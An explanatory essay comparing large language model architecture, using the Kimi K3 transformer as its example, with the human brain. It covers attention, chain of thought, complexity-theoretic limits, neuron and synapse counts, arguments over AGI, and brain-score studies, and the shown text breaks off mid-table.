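# Large language models and the human brain: are the architectures comparable, and which differences matter for learning new skills?

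## The two systems and what "architecture" means

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Engineers call this kind of program a neural network, a term they borrowed from biology, where it refers to nerve cells. People disagree about whether LLMs and the human brain have comparable architectures, and whether the differences matter for learning new skills. Some think nothing in an LLM's design prevents it from reaching general intelligence, while others think senses, memory, a body and a lifetime of experience give humans a decisive advantage.

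The shared name goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* traces today's AI networks to that idea and quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. The name is therefore little evidence that the two architectures are alike. An architecture is the fixed plan of a system: its units, how they connect, how information flows and which parts can change. A difference between two architectures matters for skill learning if changing it would affect whether, or how fast, a learner picks up something new.

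### One sentence through a transformer

Almost every leading LLM uses a design called the transformer. To process an unfinished sentence such as "The violin did not fit in the case because it was too", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them in two steps.

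The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. To update "it", the layer takes the dot product of the query of "it" with the key of each token up to that point, which gives one score per token. Suppose, ignoring other words, that "violin" scores 2, "case" 1 and "because" 0. The layer exponentiates the scores (7.4, 2.7 and 1) and divides each result by their sum, so "violin" gets a weight of about 67%, "case" 24% and "because" 9%. "It" then receives the average of the three tokens' value vectors, weighted by these percentages. In symbols, token i gives token j the weight aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d) and receives Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. A real layer does this many times in parallel with different learned weights, and few of the resulting patterns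 are as easy to interpret as this one.

In the second step, each token's vector passes separately through a feed-forward block, which consists of large tables of weights with a simple nonlinear function between them. These blocks contain most of a big model's weights. Many recent models split each block into sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way to give a model more capacity without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it.

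After the last layer, the network uses the vector at "too" to score every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. "Big" might get 70%, and "small" might get 15% because the case could be the problem. The software picks one token, appends it to the sentence and starts another run through the network, called a forward pass, to get the next token.

Companies keep the designs of many leading models secret, but the Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of its Kimi K3. According to the team's announcement (Kimi, 2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. It has 93 layers. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, explains that only 24 of them attend to all the earlier text. The other 69 use a variant of attention that needs less computation and stores information about earlier text in a state of fixed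 size. This mix is now common. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that, among seven models from 2026, a median of one layer in four attended to all the earlier text. In K3.1 Pro, the November update, a learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for each query in the 24 layers, so they no longer use every earlier token.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and K3's holds a million tokens. The keys and values of "The violin did not fit" depend only on those words and whatever came before them, so they stay the same when the sentence grows. Serving software therefore stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Kimi's prices reflect the saving, at 30 cents per million tokens for cached input and three dollars for uncached input.

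### Training and use

All the weights come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust every weight to make the actual next token a little more likely. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on K3's predecessor, describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. In post-training, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. K2's reinforcement learning used both real and synthetic environments.

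After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A user can fill K3's entire context window with explanations of a new card game without changing any of its 2.8 trillion weights. Whatever the model picks up about the game exists only in the text and in the stored results of processing it. None of it carries over to a new conversation unless the text is included again.

Chain of thought extends what a frozen model can do. A single forward pass through K3 always has 93 layers, however hard the problem is. If the model writes out intermediate steps, each step becomes input for the next pass, and the computation can continue for as long as the context window allows. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) explains that this gives the model more computation over the question and more information on which to base its answer. The paper cites an experiment with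 gambles in which LLMs chose almost perfectly rationally when they reasoned first. When they didn't, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. In current models, the written reasoning is part of how the model works. Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier reasoning left in the context, and warns that output may become highly unstable if the harness, the software around the model, fails to pass that reasoning back.

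### The brain at the same level of detail

A neuron receives chemical signals on branches called dendrites. If enough of them excite it, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon and triggers the release of chemicals onto other neurons at contact points called synapses. Some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them. A neuron can convey information through the rate and timing of its spikes, as well as through whether it fires at all.

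When a person reads the violin sentence, light hits the retina and signals travel to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The first visual areas there respond to lines and edges, and later ones respond to more complex shapes. Other regions of cortex handle language. The McGovern Institute's *What powerful new bots like ChatGPT tell us about intelligence* (2023) describes this division of labour as surprisingly specific, with separate circuits for language, recognising faces and working out what other people think. The structures beneath the cortex are wired quite differently. The hippocampus is needed to form new memories of events and also helps with navigation. The basal ganglia help to select actions and learn which ones bring reward, while the cerebellum tunes movement and timing.

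Within one forward pass of a transformer, information flows from lower layers to higher ones, and a top-layer result can reach the lower layers again only through the output token. Brain areas send signals back as well as forward, in loops that keep running whether or not the person speaks. The brain is also active when it has no task. *The restless brain* reports that the brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and that a demanding task often adds less than 5% to its baseline consumption. In addition to fast signals, the brain uses neuromodulators, chemicals that spread over wide regions and change how whole circuits respond over seconds to minutes.

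Nor does the brain have a switch between training and use. Reading a sentence can change synapses, and a reader may remember tomorrow that the violin did not fit, although nobody ran a training stage overnight. (Something a little like one may happen anyway, since sleep helps to consolidate memories.)

### Neurons, synapses, parameters and watts

People who compare the two systems usually cite numbers, and the biological ones are less certain than they look. The common figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains, all from men. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and the difference has no clear explanation. About 16 billion neurons are in the cortex, according to *The uniqueness of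 the human brain*, and most of the rest are in the cerebellum.

Synapse counts are even less certain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published estimates, including a textbook figure of 100 trillion for the whole brain and another of 150 trillion for the neocortex alone, which cannot both be right. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) maps one cubic millimetre of cortex from a patient with epilepsy, containing about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. About two thirds of those cells were glia, the brain's support cells, so the sample had roughly 8,000 synapses per neuron, compared with the 1,000 assumed in the textbook total.

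*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the brain's power use at about 15 watts, and Quanta Magazine puts it at about 20. Kimi does not give a wattage for K3 but recommends running it on 64 or more accelerator chips. If each chip draws a kilowatt, which is a rough assumption, 64 chips would draw 64 kilowatts, though they would serve many users at once.

| Quantity | Figure | Source |
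|---|---|---|
| Neurons, human brain | 61–99 billion | Goriely |
| Neurons, cortex only | about 16 billion | *The uniqueness of the human brain* |
| Synapses, human brain | 100 trillion, possibly several times more | Nowinski |
| Power, human brain | 15–20 watts | *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*; Quanta Magazine |
| Parameters, Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active per token | Kimi |
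| Hardware, Kimi K3 | 64 or more accelerators | Kimi |

The brain's 100 trillion synapses outnumber K3's 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights) by about 36 to 1, but this ratio is a poor measure of relative size because a synapse is more complex than a parameter. A parameter is one number, and Moonshot stores K3's weights in a four-bit format, which allows at most sixteen values before scaling. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* reviews how much synapses differ in the size of their release sites and in the amount of transmitter they hold ready, both of which affect how reliably a signal gets across. Neuromodulators can also alter a synapse's effect from one minute to the next. The brain adds and removes synapses as it learns, whereas K3's number of parameters is fixed.

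However, a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so one parameter may be used a million times in a full context window, while a synapse serves only the two cells it connects. None of this establishes how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Energy use is also hard to compare, because it is unclear whether the energy used to train the brain should be counted over one lifetime or over hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

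### Three meanings of "comparable"

Marr, a computational neuroscientist, argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding any information-processing machine means explaining it at three levels. His example was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds, which is the right operation partly because the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A child who adds from right to left and carries the one may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, with entirely different parts.

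At the computational level, two systems are comparable if they solve the same problem. Developers specify an LLM's problem, which is first to predict the next token and then to earn reward on tasks. Ku and colleagues describe how next-token prediction affected GPT-4, a model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. These figures are out of date because today's models can count item by item in a chain of thought before they answer, but they show how a training objective can shape behaviour on a seemingly unrelated task. The brain's problem overlaps with the LLM's, since people predict upcoming words as part of processing language, but nobody specified it, and it also includes keeping a body alive.

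Two systems have comparable algorithms if they use similar representations and similar steps. An LLM's architecture reveals little about its algorithm, because the model learns the algorithm in training. K3 has the same architecture before training, when it can do nothing, as after it. Researchers have to infer the algorithm from behaviour or from the network's internal activity. Some of the behavioural evidence suggests a similarity with people. Ku and colleagues report that models which process images mix up the colours and shapes of objects in a crowded scene, much as people do when they have to take in many objects at once. Those models date from 2024 or so. Current ones can work on an image in several steps, and Kimi reports that K3's score on a chart-reading test rises from 84.8 to 91.3 when it can use Python. But success at the same task is weak evidence of the same method. The McGovern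 Institute describes work in which Ila Fiete's group trained networks to keep track of position from changing velocity, which specialised neurons called grid cells do in the brain. Many of the networks learned to do this without developing anything like grid cells.

The two systems differ at the implementation level, but the Tinkertoy machine is a good reason not to give that difference much weight. It matters mainly where the parts make some algorithms efficient and others inefficient. Marr's example is wiring. Brains can grow connections in three dimensions, so each neuron can have thousands of them, which favours doing many things in parallel.

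Architecture fits awkwardly into this scheme. Marr's book mentions "detailed computer architecture" at the bottom level, with the hardware. But a transformer's architecture stays the same on a different make of chip, and it does not fix the algorithm, which is learned in training, so it belongs somewhere between algorithm and hardware. An earlier version of the scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had a level there called "mechanisms", making four in all. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) instead splits the bottom level into a system's internal causal structure, its functions as an organism and its coupling to its surroundings, and a body would be relevant to the last two.

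Saying that brains and LLMs share an architecture because both consist of simple units with adjustable connections compares their mechanisms only very coarsely. The same description fits the 1958 perceptron, a machine that learned to guess whether the next hole in a punched card would be on the left or the right.

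## The argument that no architectural barrier exists

People who expect LLMs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly the ability to learn and do whatever people can, often argue from the brain:

1. The human brain is a neural network.
2. The human brain is generally intelligent.
3. An LLM is a neural network.
4. So being a neural network does not prevent an LLM from being generally intelligent.

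One generally intelligent network is enough to refute the claim that networks cannot be intelligent, just as one bat refutes the claim that mammals cannot fly. People who make this claim usually dismiss LLMs as nothing but numbers or nothing but prediction. The blog post *How do you think brains work?* replies that each neuron is "extremely dumb" too, and that brains are just physics in the same sense that LLMs are just maths. It also acknowledges that the two architectures are strikingly different.

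But the fact that one neural network can learn a skill does not show that another can. The argument would work just as well if the 1958 perceptron replaced the LLM in the third premise, yet a single-layer perceptron cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold t. To output yes when either input is on alone, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. To output no when both are off, it needs t ≥ 0. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it also outputs yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this error, but adding a second layer does. A neural network can therefore have an architectural barrier, and whether an LLM has one depends on its particular design.

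Some people add that training will produce whatever structure intelligence needs. In *how do short-timeliners reason about the differences between brain and AI?*, a forum discussion from the time of GPT-4, one participant reasons that evolution is a training process and brains are neural networks. Another answers that evolution shaped the brain's structure over many generations, whereas training is more like the development of one individual. That is a fair point about transformers, since training adjusts K3's weights but never adds a loop between its layers. Engineers make that kind of change between models.

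### How far back would a new design branch off?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander predicts that AGI "will very likely use neural networks" because the brain is one and is already generally intelligent. This goes further than the argument above. The brain shows that one route exists, but engineers might take another, just as they built aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings. The prediction is reasonable mainly because neural networks have also produced most of the recent progress in AI.

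Alexander then asks how much of today's design an AGI would keep if LLMs turned out to be a dead end. He arranges the main discoveries as a family tree and asks which would be the last "common ancestor" of AGI and LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 or chain of thought in 2024. On Alexander's reading, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would keep deep learning but drop LLMs, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. The researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks the cortex runs a learning algorithm that LLMs lack, would presumably also place the split before the transformer.

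Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate how long a new branch might take. Under this rule of thumb, a wait that has already lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. In its usual form, the chance of still waiting after another *t* years is a/(a + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning is sixteen years old on this dating, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as that within a little over five years. These forecasts are weak because the rule uses only the age of the last breakthrough.

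The tree is more useful than the dates. Its latest branch, chain of thought, greatly extended what the transformer can compute without changing its architecture. So a small change might be enough to overcome even a real barrier in today's LLMs.

### Four possible barriers

Imagine a game in which someone shuffles five cups and the player has to say where each one ended up. An architecture could stand in the way of learning it in four ways:

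- What the network can express: does any setting of the weights play the game correctly?
- What training can find: if such weights exist, does the training procedure reach them?
- How much data that takes: does the learner need one explanation or a million games?
- Whether the system can keep changing: if someone teaches it a new version of the game today, can it still play tomorrow?

Whether an architecture can express a skill, whether training will produce that skill, and whether the trained model can later learn new ones are separate questions, but people often answer one and take the others as settled. A proof that an architecture can express a skill is no evidence that training will succeed, and a model that masters one skill in training may be unable to acquire another afterwards.

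### What a network can express

In 1989, George Cybenko and others proved the universal approximation theorem, the best-known result on which functions neural networks can represent. According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units.

For a function of one input, a sum of simple units can follow the curve in short straight pieces. Each unit uses r(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it lets the output bend at one point. Between 0 and 1, the sum 0.25r(x) + 0.5r(x − 0.25) + 0.5r(x − 0.5) + 0.5r(x − 0.75) stays within 0.016 of x². Pieces half as long would cut the maximum error to a quarter.

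The universal approximation theorem is weak support for the claim that no architectural barrier exists. With ten grid points for each input, a function of ten inputs needs ten billion grid points, and the theorem gives no method for finding the network's weights. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function, so this property alone doesn't show that a system can become intelligent. The theorem also assumes an input of fixed size, while some tasks, such as following a list of cup swaps, have inputs of any length.

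The fixed number of layers starts to matter when the sequence of swaps is long. Suppose the cups are labelled A to E and start in the order ABCDE. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, then swapping 2 and 3 gives CABDE, and swapping 1 and 5 gives EABDC. The obvious method is to remember the current arrangement, one of 120, and update it after each swap. A thousand swaps then take a thousand steps, each depending on the result of the last, while one forward pass through K3 has 93 layers.

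A network can do better by working in parallel. One layer can combine each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement without knowing where the cups are. The next layer can merge these pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds of merging are enough for a thousand swaps, and twenty for a million. But the network has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list will still need more rounds than the network has layers.

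*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) states the limit exactly. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates check whether most of their inputs are on. The cup game belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The game is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so a TC⁰ circuit for it would give TC⁰ circuits for the whole class. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can play the game in one pass on lists of every length. This holds only with five or more cups, and the mathematics behind that threshold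 also explains why equations of the fifth degree have no general formula, while those of the fourth degree do.

The limit concerns growth, so a fixed number of layers can still be enough for long inputs in practice. At one round per layer, the 24 layers of K3 that attend to all the earlier text would be enough for any list of swaps that fits into its million-token window. The theorem assumes ordinary attention, so K3's other 69 layers, which carry a running state, need separate analysis. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules, so a model that had to do this in one pass could run out of layers on a much shorter list.

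### How chain of thought lifts the limit

With a chain of thought, the model can write the arrangement after each swap: CBADE, then CABDE, then EABDC. Each forward pass only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap and combine them, which takes the same small amount of work however many swaps are on the list.

Merrill and Sabharwal show how the model's power depends on the length of the chain. If the chain grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, including a 120-state machine that can play the cup game. If the chain can grow as any power of the input's length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which computer scientists usually treat as the efficiently solvable ones. For a chain of about t tokens, the bounds are TIME(t)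 ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n), where n is the length of the input and CoT(t) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with that chain. TIME(t) and SPACE(t + log n) are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps and with about t + log n cells of memory, respectively.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token it writes represents one step of the machine. To determine which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer has to find the most recent earlier step at which the machine was at the same place on the tape. It turns each position x into the vector φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1)/√(2x² + 2) and compares positions by taking dot products, which equal 1 if the positions are the same and are smaller otherwise.

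For positions 3 and 4 it is 0.997, but for positions 300 and 301 it falls short of 1 by less than a ten-billionth, a difference far too small for the 16-bit numbers common in AI hardware to capture. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text, and idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best matches. They also change the standard design slightly. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist for this idealised transformer, not how K3 works through a problem. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues that, with finite precision, a chain of thought lets a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need a growing number of layers.

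*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the cup problem on small transformers, most with four layers. Each input was a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to give their combined effect. Models that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. When the researchers erased this written chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models trained without a chain solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed.

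He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. These results are harder to interpret than those for the cups, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on such problems. A model that has learned to rely on a chain may also do worse without it than a model that never had one.

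A written chain of reasoning therefore gives a transformer the kind of serial depth that brains get from their loops. The lack of loops inside a forward pass does not prevent the transformer from computing the answer, as long as the chain fits in the context window.

### Is the limit on a single pass proven?

The five-cup limit depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which nobody seems to have proved as of early December 2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproven. AI models have solved many old problems in theoretical computer science since then, but He and colleagues still treated the separation as an assumption in September, and it does not appear in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of an OpenAI model's results that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow put online in October.

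In November Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year so far, but he explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The next day, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reported further AI proofs, including one of the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, but none about TC⁰ and NC¹.

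Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP, the field's most famous conjecture, is not far off. Fortnow disagrees, writing in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that there are still no good approaches to it. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

A single pass has limits even if the conjecture is false, at least when the model stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. He and colleagues also cover this case, in which one pass falls into AC⁰, a smaller class without the gates that check for a majority. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. Tracking two cups is enough to reach this limit, because their order after a long list of "swap" and "leave" instructions depends on whether the number of swaps is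 odd.

### Is human intelligence general at all?

In a December 2025 interview, LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis wrote that every finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

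LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper can carry out any computation, but said that most computations would be hopelessly inefficient that way. He compared this with universal approximation, where two layers are enough in theory but almost every interesting function needs an impractical number of units.

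He also argued, by counting, that the brain can carry out only a vanishingly small share of the possible ways to sort visual inputs into "yes" and "no". The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. If 32 bits are enough to describe each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, those synapses have at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings, so the brain can carry out at most that many of the sortings.

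The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical system. K3's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each allow about 2^(1.1 × 10¹³) settings, which is also a negligible share of the possible sortings. Nearly all of those sortings are patternless, and no person or machine would have reason to learn them. The argument from the brain also doesn't require universal intelligence. If "generally intelligent" means "able to learn what people can learn", the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion still answers the objection that a mere network could never learn those things. LeCun's point about efficiency still holds under this definition, because a system will never acquire a skill that it could learn only with unlimited time and data.

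### What training can find

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no practical training method can produce human-like intelligence. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and can sample freely from a record of what people do in different situations. The engineer has to find a program, below a certain length, that behaves as a person might at least slightly more often than chance would allow. The proof that this is intractable runs roughly as follows:

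1. Some sets of data fit a short program perfectly. For others, no short program predicts better than chance.
2. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Van Rooij and colleagues take this from earlier work in complexity theory.
3. A fast method for the engineer's task would tell the cases apart, since the engineer could run it and check whether the resulting program beats chance.
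4. So if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which nearly all experts believe, the engineer's task has none either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the systems companies build in the near future can be no more than decoys that look like human intelligence.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every distribution of situations and behaviours, including distributions built to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. Guerzhoy argues that to repair the proof, its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this distribution is itself hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive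 bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer some solutions over others, which can make a problem easy for one system and infeasible for another.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, because hard problems often have easy instances. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the NP-hard example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, but the answer might be easy to spot if a company's 300 employees had all befriended one another. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with neural networks that do well on the problems people care about. LeCun's counting argument leads to a similar conclusion. A learner that had to be ready for every possible function would make no progress, and people and LLMs both learn by being biased towards the kinds of pattern that the world contains.

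The theorem has also been a poor forecast of AI progress since 2024, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have both proved VP ≠ VNP. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that proving theorems is not the same as behaving like a person in every situation, but a method that can find such proofs is finding more than decoys.

This proof fails, but training may still not find everything a transformer can express. A reader's comment on Computational Complexity (2025) suggests that whenever a TC⁰ circuit for a problem exists, some algorithm may be able to find it or a good approximation. This is a guess from experience, and there is little theory to replace it. Fortnow writes that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

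Some partial results exist for chains of thought. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows that rewarding only the final answer during training can teach a transformer to reason in steps if the training data are right. Whether a model acquires a skill can therefore depend on its training examples, even when the architecture allows the skill.

### Data and continued change

The cup game also shows how architecture can affect the amount of data a learner needs. Five cups have 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a learner that writes down the arrangement after each swap has only 1,200 combinations to learn. A learner that memorised the answers to whole lists of twenty swaps would have to learn 10²⁰ lists. Real learners generalise, so neither number is an estimate of how many examples a model would need, but the gap shows why a way of breaking a task into steps can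 matter as much as a larger network.

A person can learn the game from one explanation, and so can a current LLM with the explanation in its prompt. Both already know what cups and swaps are. Defenders of the head-start argument say evolution and childhood gave the person much more of this kind of preparation.

The argument from the brain is weakest on continued change. The brain becomes generally intelligent while its connections change throughout life, so it is not an example of a generally intelligent network that, like K3, stops changing when its training ends.

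## What brain recordings show about shared computation

The argument from the brain would be much stronger if LLMs and brains processed language in the same way, because the brain would then show that something close to an LLM's algorithm can be part of a general intelligence. To test whether they do, researchers compare an LLM's internal activity with brain recordings from people who read or hear the same text.

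### How to calculate a brain score

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used recordings of six people who each read 243 sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the model the same sentences and save the vector that one of its layers computes for each.
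2. For each voxel, fit a linear map from the model to the brain. The map is a list of weights, one for each entry in the model's vector, chosen so that the weighted sum comes close to the voxel's recorded activity.
3. Use the map to predict the voxel's activity for sentences left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity is the raw score.
4. Divide the raw score by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score that the recordings allow.

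Step 2 finds the weights w that minimise Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|², where xᵢ is the model's vector for sentence i, yᵢ is the voxel's response and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty and the left-out sentences are necessary because the vectors are so long. Each vector from GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers, so with only 243 sentences, some set of weights would almost certainly fit the voxel's responses perfectly even if they were random.

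Step 4 is needed because a brain never responds to the same sentence exactly the same way twice, and the scanner adds noise. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) estimates a separate ceiling for each person and, as is common, reports only the model's best layer. Parra puts the ceiling at 0.32. The best model in that study had a brain score of 0.65, so its raw correlation was about 0.65 × 0.32 = 0.21, and it predicted roughly 4% of the variation in an average voxel.

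### What a high score can mean

A high score means that a linear formula can predict some of the brain's activity from the model's. It doesn't show how either system arrived at that activity. In the cup game, one player might update the arrangement after every swap while another merges the swaps in pairs. Both end with the same arrangement, so a linear formula would perfectly predict one player's final state from the other's, even though they used different algorithms.

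Model vectors and brain recordings might also correlate for a trivial reason. If a listener's attention drifts during a story and the model's vectors change with position in the text, position alone will produce a correlation. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much adding the model's vectors improves a baseline that predicts brain activity from only position and the number of words per second.

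Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that very different designs predict brain activity, including transformers that read from left to right, transformers that read in both directions, and older recurrent networks. There is no clear agreement on which does best. Predicting brain activity well is therefore weak evidence that any one of these architectures resembles the brain's.

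### The founding result and its re-analysis

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three existing sets of brain recordings. Ten people had read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five had read 52 sentences while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity, and five had listened to eight stories in a scanner. GPT-2 XL reached the noise ceiling on one dataset, accounting for all the variance that any model could explain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better. Even untrained transformers did surprisingly well, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as a sign that the architecture itself might be brain-like.

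Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, repeated the analysis and traced much of this to how Schrimpf's team split the data. The team assigned sentences to fitting and testing at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain activity at neighbouring moments is similar for reasons that have little to do with the text, so a model can score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar vectors. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that did only this and contained no information about language. It matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets.

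Holding out whole passages instead reduced the artificial model's score to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also dropped but stayed above zero. The link between next-word prediction and brain score disappeared among models that take context into account. A baseline of position and word rate, with fixed word vectors added for one dataset, accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained, which leaves little support for the claim that the architecture is brain-like.

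However, a baseline that includes position may remove some real language processing, because activity at many of the electrodes rose over the course of a sentence as the reader put its meaning together. The re-analysis also covers only these three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues found randomly mixed splits in only one of 28 studies that used other recordings. Studies with longer stories often find that better next-word predictors match the brain better.

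### Similar stages in a similar order

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models and brains go through similar stages when they process a word. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracked changes in their brains' magnetic fields over fractions of a second. The researchers also gave the text of the audiobooks to 22 models.

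Here the linear map ran in the other direction, from brain to model. For nine layers of each model, the researchers measured how well brain activity at each moment around the start of a word predicted the layer's activity. They then correlated the time at which each layer's match peaked with the layer's depth. Averaged over nine models, the correlation was 0.99, meaning that deeper layers best matched later brain responses.

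Untrained models did not show this order. Mamba did, although it uses a running state instead of attention. So did RecurrentGemma, which relies largely on such a state. Size and context both mattered:

| What varied | Smallest | Correlation | Largest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
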